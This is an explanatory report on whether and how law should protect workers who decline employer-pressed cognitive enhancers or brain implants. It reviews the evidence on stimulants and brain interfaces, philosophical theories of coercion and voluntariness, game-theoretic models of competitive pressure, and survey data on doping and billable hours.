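# Legal protection for workers who refuse cognitive enhancement or brain implants

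## What workers might be asked to take, wear or have implanted

Cognitive enhancement is the use of a drug, device or procedure by a healthy person to improve attention, memory, wakefulness or other mental performance. Coffee is an everyday example. Possible stronger enhancers are prescription stimulants, devices that pass a current through the scalp, headsets that read brain activity, and brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine and in some designs also send signals back to the brain. If any of these comes to improve performance at work, some employers will want their staff to use it, and workers who decline will compete with workers who accept.

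Air traffic controllers in the United States work around the clock and guide about 45,000 flights a day. A panel of sleep scientists urged their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration, to abolish a rotating schedule in which shifts start earlier as the week goes on, and to require about 10 to 12 hours off before every shift. Suppose a manager leaves the schedule unchanged and offers the midnight crew modafinil, a prescription drug that keeps people awake. The manager says the drug is optional, but most of the crew take it, and the one controller who would rather not now looks less reliable than her colleagues. Can she refuse and keep her shifts, her prospects and her job?

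The scene is imaginary for now, because American civil aviation rules restrict stimulants. The FAA's *Therapeutic Drug Guidelines for Air Traffic Control Specialists* (2016) list modafinil, Ritalin and Adderall as "not acceptable" for controllers. Under the FAA's *Do Not Issue (DNI) Medications* (2023), medical examiners must not issue a certificate to an applicant who takes stimulants. By contrast, *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the air forces of Singapore, the United States, India and France have approved modafinil against fatigue.

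### Where enhancement begins and ends

*Pills or Push-Ups?* adopts the usual definition of enhancement in the literature, an intervention that aims to improve mental functioning beyond what good health requires. Treatment restores or preserves health. A worker with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who takes methylphenidate (Ritalin) to concentrate as well as everyone else is receiving treatment, while a colleague with no diagnosis who takes the same pill is using it for enhancement. Some interventions are both. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, call these "therapeutic enhancements" and give the example of a person with paralysis who controls a computer by thought. The technology serves a medical purpose but also lets the person do something that healthy colleagues cannot.

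Performance maintenance means holding off fatigue. The controller's tablet is an example, since it should bring her performance at four in the morning closer to her own level at noon. But a crew that works well at four in the morning can also take on more night shifts, and the drug has then increased what the crew can do. Wakefulness drugs still count as cognitive enhancement in the broad sense, because the people who take them are healthy. Trials in tired people need to be considered separately from trials in rested people, because their results are very different.

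Tools such as laptops and AI assistants improve the work without changing the worker. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic for its user but doesn't make her better at mathematics. Headsets are harder to classify. One that beeps when the wearer's attention drifts may help her concentrate without acting directly on the brain, while one that delivers a current for the same purpose does act on the brain. An employer might want either for the same reason. For the worker, the practical difference between tools, drugs and implants is how easily she can stop using them. She can shut a laptop at the end of a shift, but a drug is still in her body when she goes home, and an implant stays in until a surgeon removes it.

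### Modafinil and other stimulants

Methylphenidate slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline from the gaps between nerve cells. Both are chemical messengers involved in motivation and alertness. Dextroamphetamine does this too and also makes the cells release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, also acts partly on dopamine, but researchers have not settled how it works. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that promotes sleepiness.

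The drugs help people who are tired. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues tested 32 members of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, two thirds of them pilots, on three nights. Just after midnight, after about 17 hours awake, the volunteers took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. Until eight in the morning they repeatedly steered a dot across a screen, watched for rare signals and pressed a button as fast as they could. Both drugs beat placebo on five of six measures, including sleepiness. Eight hours after the dose, modafinil was ahead of caffeine on reaction speed and sleepiness, which is consistent with it staying in the body longer. This is also a drawback for night workers, because the median level of modafinil in the blood was the same at eight in the morning, when they want to go to bed, as it had been at three.

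Modafinil does not benefit everyone equally. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reported lasting differences between people in how the drug affects their alertness. Singapore's air force makes each crew member take modafinil on the ground first, to rule out side effects that would matter in flight (Ooi, Wong and See, 2019, *Modafinil as a Stimulant for Military Aviators*). Stimulants also do not remove the fatigue itself. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review of the options, treats them as a last resort after sleep and naps.

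Rested people gain much less. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They expressed the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. The gap was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, and they found no effect for dextroamphetamine. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.12 moves an average person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place from the bottom. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), an analysis of 19 trials, found a gap of 0.10, almost the same as the 2020 figure for modafinil. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an older and far larger estimate for methylphenidate, 1.4,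 but still concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues gave 48 healthy young men a placebo on one day and either methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. A day after learning a list of 72 words, the men on methylphenidate recalled about 21 of them, compared with 14 after placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times. Modafinil made no significant difference on any test, but with only 16 men per drug, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

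Laboratory tests are often easy, and the drugs may help only when the work is hard. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, healthy volunteers on modafinil did better at the most difficult stages of memory and problem-solving tests, which gives this idea some support. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the knapsack problem, which is computationally hard. A person sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must pick the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of items that trying them all is impractical, and a good answer takes a systematic approach. Forty people aged 18 to 35 worked through eight such puzzles, twice each, in four sessions at least a week apart, after a dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil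 or placebo.

The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones after placebo. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they moved six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack. Modafinil increased time and moves by less, and those increases may be due to chance. On all three drugs, each move added less value, and the total value they packed fell slightly. Their first full knapsack was also more random, which suggests that they tried harder but planned worse.

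People who gained more per move than others on placebo tended to drop below average on the drugs, and weaker performers tended to rise above it, a reversal the averages don't show. According to Good Morning America, people in the top quarter on placebo often landed in the bottom quarter on methylphenidate. Participants took single doses at the high end of clinical practice, so the experiment doesn't show what months of smaller doses would do. Still, the results suggest that an employer who gave the drugs to its best workers could make their performance worse.

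Another risk is abuse, and *The impact of neuroscience on society* notes that the law tightly restricts amphetamine and methylphenidate for this reason. Modafinil carries a lower risk of abuse but still requires a prescription. Sports authorities ban all three drugs.

### Currents and headsets

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp to make the nerve cells underneath slightly more or less ready to fire. Early experiments reported better working memory, but a 2015 review by Horvath, Forte and Carter of single-session experiments in healthy people found no evidence of any cognitive effect. In 2017, Medina and Cason judged that the published studies of working memory had no evidential value. Steenbergen and colleagues found in 2016 that a headset sold to the public made working memory worse. Erler and Müller cite a good safety profile in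 both healthy people and patients, with open questions about long-term use.

Most wearable interfaces only read brain activity. An electroencephalography (EEG) headset records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and software turns it into a score for attention or tiredness. BrainCo, a company whose headband some Chinese schools have tried, says that teachers' data from the band can be used in games that train concentration. Erler and Müller report doubts about that claim and about how reliably such headsets measure anything. Even an accurate attention score may not distinguish a worker absorbed in a spreadsheet from one absorbed in a phone. The wearer may also concentrate harder simply because she knows that someone is watching. If an employer bases rewards and penalties on bad readings, the risk is more to her pay than to her health.

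Research systems outside the skull can do more but are less convenient. Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026) describes a system from Meta and European collaborators that decodes sentences from the brain's magnetic field. Nine volunteers each spent about ten hours in a scanner inside a shielded room, keeping still as they typed the sentences on a keyboard, and the system got 39% of the words wrong. Merge Labs has raised $252 million to explore ultrasound as another way to reach the brain without electrodes, but that funding is not evidence that the technology would benefit healthy users.

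### Implants

An implant puts the electrodes inside the head, where the signal is clearer. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads into the brain. Synchron inserts its device through a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of interfaces that restore speech, notes that accuracy can decline over time and that many systems need long training or repeated recalibration. Erler and Müller list the medical risks of invasive interfaces as scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage.

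The people who have accepted those risks are patients. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device, and that people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. More than 30 people had received its implant by then. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses that the implant remains investigational and that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market. China's regulator, by contrast, cleared an invasive system, Neuracle's NEO, for clinical use in March 2026. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) describes this as a world first.

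There is no sign that anyone has offered an implant to healthy people. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment, and an upcoming one for severe vision loss. It also quotes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who says he found work through the implant. Nobody has shown that the implant would give a healthy worker an advantage over a colleague using a keyboard.

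Musk wants to go beyond treating patients and merge people with machines, which would mean lastingly connecting a healthy person's brain to computers or AI so that the two work as one system. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Musk sees Arbaugh as a possible first step towards this. Musk argues that advancing AI will otherwise make people obsolete, but that doesn't establish whether an implant could keep anyone competitive with AI. Erler and Müller observe that how the merger would happen is much less clear than the reasons given for it.

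### Forecasts, and the pull of a false belief

On 24 November 2026 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, predicted that non-invasive brain interfaces would be part of daily life by the end of the decade, first for turning intentions into commands and eventually for amplifying creativity, judgement and memory. He doubted that many people without a medical need would have an operation on their brain just to control a computer more quickly. He cited a YouGov survey of February 2024 in which one in five adults across 17 markets said they would consider a brain chip if one became available. The share was 11% in the United States and in Great Britain, and 38% in an urban sample in India.

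His evidence gives little support for so short a deadline. The Meta system would have to work outside its shielded room within about three years, and Inside BCI notes that none of the research he cites has demonstrated better memory or judgement. Another reason for caution about the survey figures is that respondents had no job at stake, so their answers are a poor guide to how many would agree if a manager asked.

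A manager might well ask workers to use the devices before they work, because a false belief that an enhancer is effective can create pressure to use it. Roberts and colleagues note that users consider stimulants effective enhancers, though the evidence so far does not support this. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* finds a "stark discrepancy" between expectations and measured effects, and attributes part of it to media talk of miracle drugs. People can also misjudge what they have taken. In the Dutch air force trial, 12 of the 32 volunteers guessed after their placebo night that they had taken a stimulant. Managers can be misled too, because the long hours and constant activity that Bowman and colleagues recorded are easy to see, while the drop in quality is visible only to someone who checks the answers. A rested analyst could therefore lose a promotion for refusing a tablet that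 would have made her work worse.

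## Requirements, competitive pressure and free choice

The analyst who loses a promotion for refusing a tablet has a grievance, but its nature depends on who wanted her to take it and what alternatives she had. In *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, Erler (2020) distinguishes three ways people can end up using an enhancement against their wishes. The first, compulsion, leaves them no way to avoid it. His examples are a government that secretly puts a drug in the water supply, or force-feeds it to people who refuse. A manager who secretly put a stimulant in the canteen coffee would also be using compulsion, on a smaller scale.

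An employer requirement is a demand that a worker use an enhancement. The worker can still refuse and face the consequences. The literature calls this direct coercion, and the term also applies when a manager expects staff to comply without stating the demand.

Competitive pressure arises because enhanced rivals perform better, even though nobody demands enhancement. Erler imagines an employer who hires the most productive applicants and doesn't care how they got that way. If a drug raises productivity and some applicants take it, the others have a reason to take it too, except a few talented enough to stay ahead without it. An applicant who can't afford the drug loses the job, but arguably nobody can coerce her into something she is unable to do. The literature's name for competitive pressure, "indirect coercion", is unfortunate because on several leading accounts such pressure isn't coercion.

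### When refusal stops being realistic

Erler's second distinction depends on the alternatives open to a worker who refuses enhancement. Coercion is conditional if she has an acceptable alternative that others can reasonably expect her to choose, and unconditional if every alternative is too bad for that. A law that punished refusal with prison would be unconditional coercion but not compulsion, because a determined person could still choose prison. A firm that hires only people willing to take a stimulant conditionally coerces an applicant who wants the job but could have a decent career elsewhere. If she never wanted the job, Erler wouldn't call it coercion.

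Conditional coercion can become unconditional without anyone making a harsher threat. Suppose one accounting firm in a city starts to require a stimulant. An accountant there can move to any of the others. Each time another firm adopts the policy, she has fewer places to go, and when the last one does, she has to take the drug or give up accounting. She might retrain if she is 25, but probably can't if she is 58 and has a mortgage. Erler describes more generally how acceptable alternatives exist at first but disappear as enhancement spreads through society. Because the last firm demands no more than the first did, a legislature that judged each firm's policy separately could miss this change.

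Competitive pressure can have the same effect as a requirement. Erler imagines universities where so many students use enhancers that standards rise and almost no one can earn a degree without them. This pressure is unconditional only if a working life without a degree is unacceptable, and he grants that people will disagree about that. He doesn't leave the answer entirely to the worker. Someone who finds every career except supermodel unacceptable is too demanding, and someone used to mistreatment may not notice that all her options are poor.

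### Three philosophical tests

Much of the modern discussion of coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account, one person coerces another out of an action if he aims to stop her and credibly tells her he will bring about a consequence that makes the action less attractive than refraining, and she refrains partly to avoid that consequence. In the cases this report covers, the action is staying unenhanced.

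Offers have much the same structure as threats, since a shopkeeper also attaches a consequence to not paying. Nozick distinguished them by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Refusing a threat leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. A robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, but refusing the robber puts her life at risk. If a customer refuses to pay a shopkeeper, she goes without the goods, as she would have anyway.

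But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, so the slave owner's proposal is a threat.

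Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) makes coercion depend mainly on a moral baseline. It sets two conditions: the proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion* applies this to work. One employer tells a worker to sleep with him or lose her job, and another tells her to do her duties or lose her job. The penalty is the same, but on a moralised view only the first employer coerces her. "Take modafinil or lose your job" could resemble either case, depending on whether taking modafinil can be one of her duties. Anyone applying Wertheimer's test must therefore first decide what an employer may ask, which is much of what a legislature would want to know.

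Olsaretti (2004), in *The free market, force and choice*, argues that some choices are non-voluntary even though nobody coerces the chooser. On her definition, a choice is non-voluntary if the chooser makes it because she believes every alternative is unacceptable. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells her two examples. Daisy wants to leave a city surrounded by desert but stays because the journey would kill her. She is free to leave, since nobody prevents her, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly in a city behind an impassable fence. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying. A worker who would take a stimulant anyway resembles Wendy, even if her boss also demands it.

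Whether an option is unacceptable is an objective matter, which Olsaretti ties to well-being. Colburn adds that the loss must be more than anyone could reasonably expect the person to bear, and that an option doesn't become unacceptable merely because another is far more attractive. But whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the chooser believes about her options. In one of Colburn's examples, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She acts non-voluntarily because she thinks refusing would mean death. By the same reasoning, a worker may take modafinil non-voluntarily because she wrongly believes that all her rivals take it and that she will end up destitute if she doesn't, and accurate information would be enough to make her choice voluntary.

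Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about how moral reasons affect voluntariness. A surgeon might take a wakefulness drug only because she thinks it would be wrong to operate while tired. Colburn would call her choice voluntary, since she faces no terrible personal loss if she refuses. Olsaretti replies in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that the moral character of the options can also affect whether a choice is voluntary.

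### Five cases

In each of the following cases, a worker takes a drug she would rather not take. The baseline for the Nozick verdicts is the expected course of events, because Wertheimer's test already covers the moral baseline.

If a job advertisement requires applicants to take a stimulant, an applicant who refuses is no worse off than before. Compared with the expected course of events, the employer has made her an offer. On Wertheimer's test, the requirement is a threat only if she has a right to compete for the job without the drug. Erler thinks the right to bodily integrity rules out such demands by most employers, which would make the requirement a threat. Even then, she is not coerced on Wertheimer's test if she can find comparable work elsewhere. On Olsaretti's view, her choice to accept is voluntary if she has other decent options, but not if she accepts only to escape serious hardship.

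Suppose a manager remarks to an air traffic controller that the reliable people on nights all take something, and that he hasn't settled next month's shifts. She already has shifts and expects to keep them, so losing them would leave her worse off than she expected. If he means to influence her and she finds the hint credible, it is a threat on Nozick's test. This makes the hint more clearly coercive than the advertisement, though much harder to prove. For Wertheimer, whether it is coercive again depends on her rights and on whether she could reasonably give up the shifts. If the manager meant nothing by the remark, he hasn't threatened her, but she may still take the drug non-voluntarily because she believes she could lose her shifts by refusing.

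**Enhanced staff receive a bonus.** If basic pay is decent and stays the same, nobody has coerced or forced the worker under any of the three tests. She can refuse and be no worse off than before, she has no right to the extra money, and ordinary pay is an acceptable alternative. This can change once the bonus has become part of what staff normally earn. A firm that then takes it away from someone who stops using the drug leaves her worse off than expected, so the offer has become a threat, at least on Nozick's test.

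**A sales quota rises because rivals are enhanced.** The manager now requires 60 sales a month instead of 50 and will dismiss anyone who falls short. He hasn't mentioned drugs and doesn't mind how the sales are made. Suppose one employee can reach 60 only by taking an enhancement drug. The manager is threatening her, since she would have kept her job under the old quota, but he is doing so to make her sell more. Nozick raised the question of whether coercing someone into an end also coerces her into the only means of reaching it, and left it open. His condition that the coercer must aim to stop the action counts against coercion here, because the manager doesn't care whether she stays unenhanced. Wertheimer's first condition also fails if employers have a right to set such targets. On Olsaretti's view, her choice is non-voluntary if losing the job would mean serious hardship.

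**When every employer in a profession expects enhancement**, each job is still an offer to a newcomer, but the new expectation threatens the position of someone already in the profession. Wertheimer's second condition is much easier to meet because she has no other employer in the profession to go to. The first condition is no easier to meet, because if one employer violates nobody's rights by asking for enhancement, a hundred employers who decide separately don't either. Olsaretti's answer depends on whether the worker could make an acceptable living outside the profession.

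The last case changes if the employers act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can be coercive if the person making it is actively keeping the recipient from something better. Employers would fit this description if they agreed among themselves to demand enhancement, or if they used contracts to stop staff from joining a firm that didn't.

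| Case | Nozick: worse off than expected? | Wertheimer: wrongful threat and no reasonable choice? | Olsaretti: no acceptable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement demands a drug | No, it is an offer | Only if she has a right to compete without it and no reasonable alternative | Depends on her other options |
| Manager hints | Yes, if he means it and she believes it | Only if losing shifts for refusing would violate her rights and she can't reasonably give them up | Depends on what she believes about her options |
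| Bonus for enhanced staff | No, until the bonus becomes normal pay | No, unless basic pay falls below what she has a right to | No, if basic pay is decent |
| Quota rises because rivals are enhanced | Yes, but the threat is about sales | No, if the employer may set the quota | Yes, if dismissal means serious hardship |
| Whole profession expects enhancement | No for newcomers, yes for people already in it | Only if each demand violates her rights and she has no reasonable way out | Yes, if she can't make an acceptable living elsewhere |

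### A rule against coercion needs a coercer

Kiener reports that almost all theorists assume that coercion requires a person or group, and that circumstances alone can't coerce anybody. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* makes the stronger claim that there is no potential for coercion without someone who has the necessary powers and intentions. A law that forbade employers to coerce workers into enhancement could cover the advertisement and, with good evidence, the hint. In the quota case, a court would struggle to find anyone to restrain, because the rivals have only sold more, the customers have bought from whoever served them best, and the manager has set a target. A legislature could cap quotas, but the cap would regulate workloads and would have to apply whether or not anybody took drugs.

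Some critics of capitalism would say that the state is the coercer. They follow the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale, who argued that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to exclude others. A person with no property must then accept some employer's terms. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a blog post about a 2026 article with the same title, objects that the argument applies equally to rights over one's own body. Someone who refused to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needed it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to protect refusal at work, because a worker who turns down an implant relies on the same right over her body.

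On Olsaretti's account, people can be forced into a choice even when nobody forces them, as a critical review, Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, observes. The review quotes her comparison of a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who sells his labour at any price because the alternative is unemployment and severe hardship. Both lack an acceptable alternative. The remedy is then to provide one, and Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, reports that Olsaretti favours market regulation and a publicly funded safety net. With enough support, the saleswoman could miss her quota and leave. Erler, by contrast, sees no need for special legal protection against competitive pressure when the enhancement is safe and has no other serious drawbacks.

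A ban worded in terms of coercion could also fail to protect workers who refuse enhancement. According to Kiener, most theorists think coercion has to succeed, so a person who resists has experienced only an attempt. On that reading, an air traffic controller who took an enhancement drug under threat could claim protection, but a colleague who refused and lost her shifts could not. Drafters can avoid this by forbidding both the demand and the penalty for refusing, whatever the worker decides.

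### Consent from a worker who needs the job

An employer accused of forcing a drug or implant on a worker will often be able to show that she signed an agreement. The law normally treats contracts and waivers as void if coercion produced them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* notes. The philosopher Joan McGregor offers a reason to extend this to unequal bargains. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that coercion in a market consists in using superior bargaining power. The weaker party depends on the stronger, for instance because she has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger party takes advantage of its influence over whether she suffers a significant evil, such as a loss of security. The only large employer in a remote town would fit this description if it made an implant a condition of keeping one's job. Olsaretti's account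 supports a similar conclusion, because she holds that people are responsible for their choices only if they make them voluntarily. On this view, if the implant later injured the worker, the employer couldn't make her bear the cost on the ground that she had agreed to it.

If need invalidates a worker's consent to an implant, it seems to invalidate her consent to the rest of the contract as well, since many people accept their wages and hours for the same reason. Bornschein argues that libertarians who adopt Olsaretti's account would have to treat a contract as unenforceable whenever one party signed it because she believed she had no acceptable alternative. That would include contracts between two very poor people, which would make it harder for them to escape poverty. It would also include contracts that benefit the worker. If a worker with no other options got better pay through a union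 contract that required her to pay dues, nobody could enforce that requirement, because she accepted it non-voluntarily.

Bornschein directs his argument at libertarians, who hold that nearly all enforceable obligations require voluntary agreement. Most legal systems don't go that far. A court could enforce the wage and strike out the implant clause, which would also serve the worker better than losing the whole contract. But her weak bargaining position can't fully justify this, because it affected the wage too. The court would need a further reason for treating the implant differently, and the obvious one is that it goes into her body. Bornschein also points out that an employee who can quit at any time isn't permanently committed to anything. This argument works better for tablets than for implants, since an implant stays in her head after she resigns.

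Olsaretti has suggested a narrower rule, which Bornschein discusses. A forced exchange might be unjust only if one party intentionally and avoidably contributes to the other's being forced. Suppose a traveller lost in the desert meets someone who knows the way out. The guide does no injustice by letting the traveller follow, but does if they first demand a contract for ten years' work at subsistence wages. Bornschein doubts that the guide contributes to the forcing even then, because the traveller's real problem is being lost. If the rule holds, ordinary employment contracts would not be unjust, but an employer would act unjustly by demanding a drug that the job could do without. An employer whose competitors all had enhanced staff would say that it had no choice either, so much would depend on what counts as avoidable.

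## How competition makes an optional enhancement hard to refuse

Employers and workers may be telling the truth when they say that competition leaves them no choice about enhancement. Economists study such situations with games, simplified models in which each person's result depends on what the others do. A game with two workers is enough to show how everyone can end up taking a drug that nobody demands, and when that leaves them worse off.

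### Two workers and one promotion

Ana and Bea are equally good at their job, and one of them will get a promotion worth V, which goes to the better performer. If they perform equally well, each has an even chance, so the promotion is worth V/2 to each of them on average. Either can take an enhancement that reliably lifts her above an unenhanced rival. Its price, side effects and health risks add up to a loss of c for her. It may also give her a benefit g from higher productivity, whether or not she wins the promotion, for instance by letting her finish the same work sooner.

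If neither Ana nor Bea uses the enhancement, each expects V/2. If both use it, their chances are equal again, and each expects V/2 + g − c. If only Ana uses it, she gets V + g − c and Bea gets nothing.

If Bea stays unenhanced, taking the drug changes Ana's expected result from V/2 to V + g − c. If Bea takes the drug, taking it too changes Ana's expected result from 0 to V/2 + g − c. Ana gains V/2 + g − c whatever Bea does, so she should take the drug whenever V/2 + g is greater than c. Bea reasons the same way, so both enhance. Each then expects V/2 + g − c instead of V/2, which leaves both worse off whenever g is less than c.

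Suppose the promotion is worth 10 and the drug costs 2.

| | No productive gain (g = 0) | Productive gain of 3 (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enhances | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only Ana enhances | Ana 8, Bea 0 | Ana 11, Bea 0 |
| Both enhance | 3 each | 6 each |

With no productive gain, the drug offers only a positional benefit, which comes from being ahead of others and disappears when everyone takes the drug. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Bea would both prefer to stay off the drug, but each would be tempted to break a promise to do so, because secretly taking it would get her 8 instead of 5. With a productive gain of 3, the pressure on each of them is even stronger, yet both end up better off by 1 than they would under a ban. Competitive pressure therefore harms workers only if the productive gain is smaller than what they lose by taking the drug, however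 strong the pressure is.

The outcome also depends on who receives the gain. Suppose the firm notices the higher output, raises everyone's targets and keeps the gain of 3 per worker. Ana and Bea still take the drug to compete for the promotion, but they are back at 3 each.

Workers also don't all face the same cost. Suppose Bea has a heart condition that raises her cost to 9. Even with a productive gain of 3, the drug isn't worth taking for her, since 5 + 3 is less than 9. If Ana takes it and Bea refuses, Ana goes from 5 to 11 and Bea goes from 5 to 0. Their total rises from 10 to 11, so an economist who looked only at the total would call this an improvement.

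The waste grows with the number of rivals. If four equal workers compete for the promotion and the drug has no productive gain, each expects 2.5 without it and 0.5 once all four take it. Together they spend 8 competing for a prize of 10. With six workers, the last to decide would do better to give up on the promotion, because a one-in-six chance of winning 10 is worth less than the drug's cost of 2.

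The least realistic assumption is that the drug decides the contest. Roberts and colleagues estimated that modafinil raises rested people's scores by 0.12 standard deviations. If two people picked at random from the same group compete on one bell-curve test score, and only one has taken modafinil, she wins about 53.4 times in 100 instead of 50. If the drug doesn't make her more productive, it is worth taking only if the promotion is worth at least about 30 times what the drug costs her. For methylphenidate, which raises scores by 0.21 standard deviations, the ratio is about 17. A partnership in a law firm could easily be worth that much more than a course of tablets, but a slightly better annual review probably isn't.

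However, many workers believe the drugs are stronger than they are, and they act on that belief. If Ana and Bea both wrongly think the drug decides the contest, both take it and end up with 3 each, as they would if it worked. They may never discover the mistake, because equal rivals who both take the drug each win half the time whether or not it works.

### Hockey helmets and billable hours

The American economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in ice hockey in 1973. Many players went without helmets although they knew the danger. A player who wore one alone risked a small disadvantage, so players who wouldn't choose to wear one could still favour a rule requiring everyone to do so. Playing without a helmet corresponds to taking the drug. When every player does it, nobody gains an advantage, and players still suffer head injuries.

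In the rat race that George Akerlof described in 1976, able workers waste effort partly to prove their ability, a motive missing from the hockey example. Employers often can't see how able a worker is, but they can see whether she keeps up with a fast assembly line. Able workers therefore accept a faster line than they would like, because on a slower one they would have to share the rewards with less able colleagues.

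Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied this idea to large law firms, using data they collected from two of them. Partners in such firms share their income, so each partner loses money if the firm promotes someone who then works less hard. The partners want junior lawyers, called associates, who are inclined to work very hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they look at indicators of it, especially the hours an associate bills to clients. Associates respond by billing more hours, and Landers and colleagues found evidence that this leads them to work inefficiently long hours. Data from two firms are limited evidence about the legal profession, and even more limited evidence about other kinds of work.

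Later polls of lawyers fit the account. ABA Journal's *Such a Deal* (2007) reports a survey in which 84.2% of associates were willing to earn less in exchange for lower billable-hour requirements. Above the Law notes that this was an unscientific online poll with 2,377 respondents. Overworked lawyers may have been more likely to answer it. In 2024 the recruiter Major, Lindsey & Africa surveyed more than 500 associates from Generation Z, and WorkLife (2024) reports that over half would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours.

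Few associates arrange a lighter load for themselves, which may be because asking would mark them as people the partners don't want to promote. Another possible reason is that firms rarely offer the choice. In 2007 Perkins Coie was one of a handful that let associates forgo a pay rise if they didn't want to bill more than 2,000 hours a year. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

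Long hours tend to go with faster-rising pay. In *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, Gicheva (2013) found that among people who worked more than 47 hours a week, five extra hours went with an additional 1% of annual wage growth. This may be partly because ambitious people both work longer hours and advance faster. But if workers believe that the hours themselves are rewarded, a drug that keeps them awake seems worth taking, even if it doesn't improve the quality of their work.

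Such a drug would also make long hours less reliable as evidence of stamina. A firm that rewards late nights for that reason would start to promote people who had a prescription. Once most associates took the drug, long hours would no longer distinguish anyone, and a firm that kept relying on them would have to look for even longer ones. The associate who refused would then look less committed than before, although she hadn't changed her habits.

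### How many athletes dope

Elite sport comes closer to the game than office work does, because medals depend on rank and an athlete gains little from running faster if her rivals speed up too. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees tests of several hundred thousand blood and urine samples a year, and 1–2% are positive. Records that track athletes' blood values over time suggest that about 14% of athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 competitors about their own doping, conducted in 2011 at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar.

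An athlete who admits to doping risks her career, so the researchers used a method that hides what each answer means. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording. A tablet asked each athlete to think of someone whose date of birth she knew, without saying who. If that date fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, she answered whether the birthday was between January and June. If it fell later in the month, she answered whether she had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and couldn't tell which question she had answered, so a yes didn't incriminate her.

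They could still work out a rate for the whole group. Of every 1,000 athletes, about 330 should get the birthday question, and about half of those, 165, should say yes. If 457 of the 1,000 say yes, the other 292 must come from the roughly 670 who got the doping question, which means 43.6% of those 670 are dopers.

That was the estimate for the World Championships, and for the Pan-Arab Games it was 57.1%. According to the University of Tübingen, only 0.5% of drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive. Because the question covered every banned substance and method, the answers don't show how many athletes used any particular drug, as the 2026 review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes.

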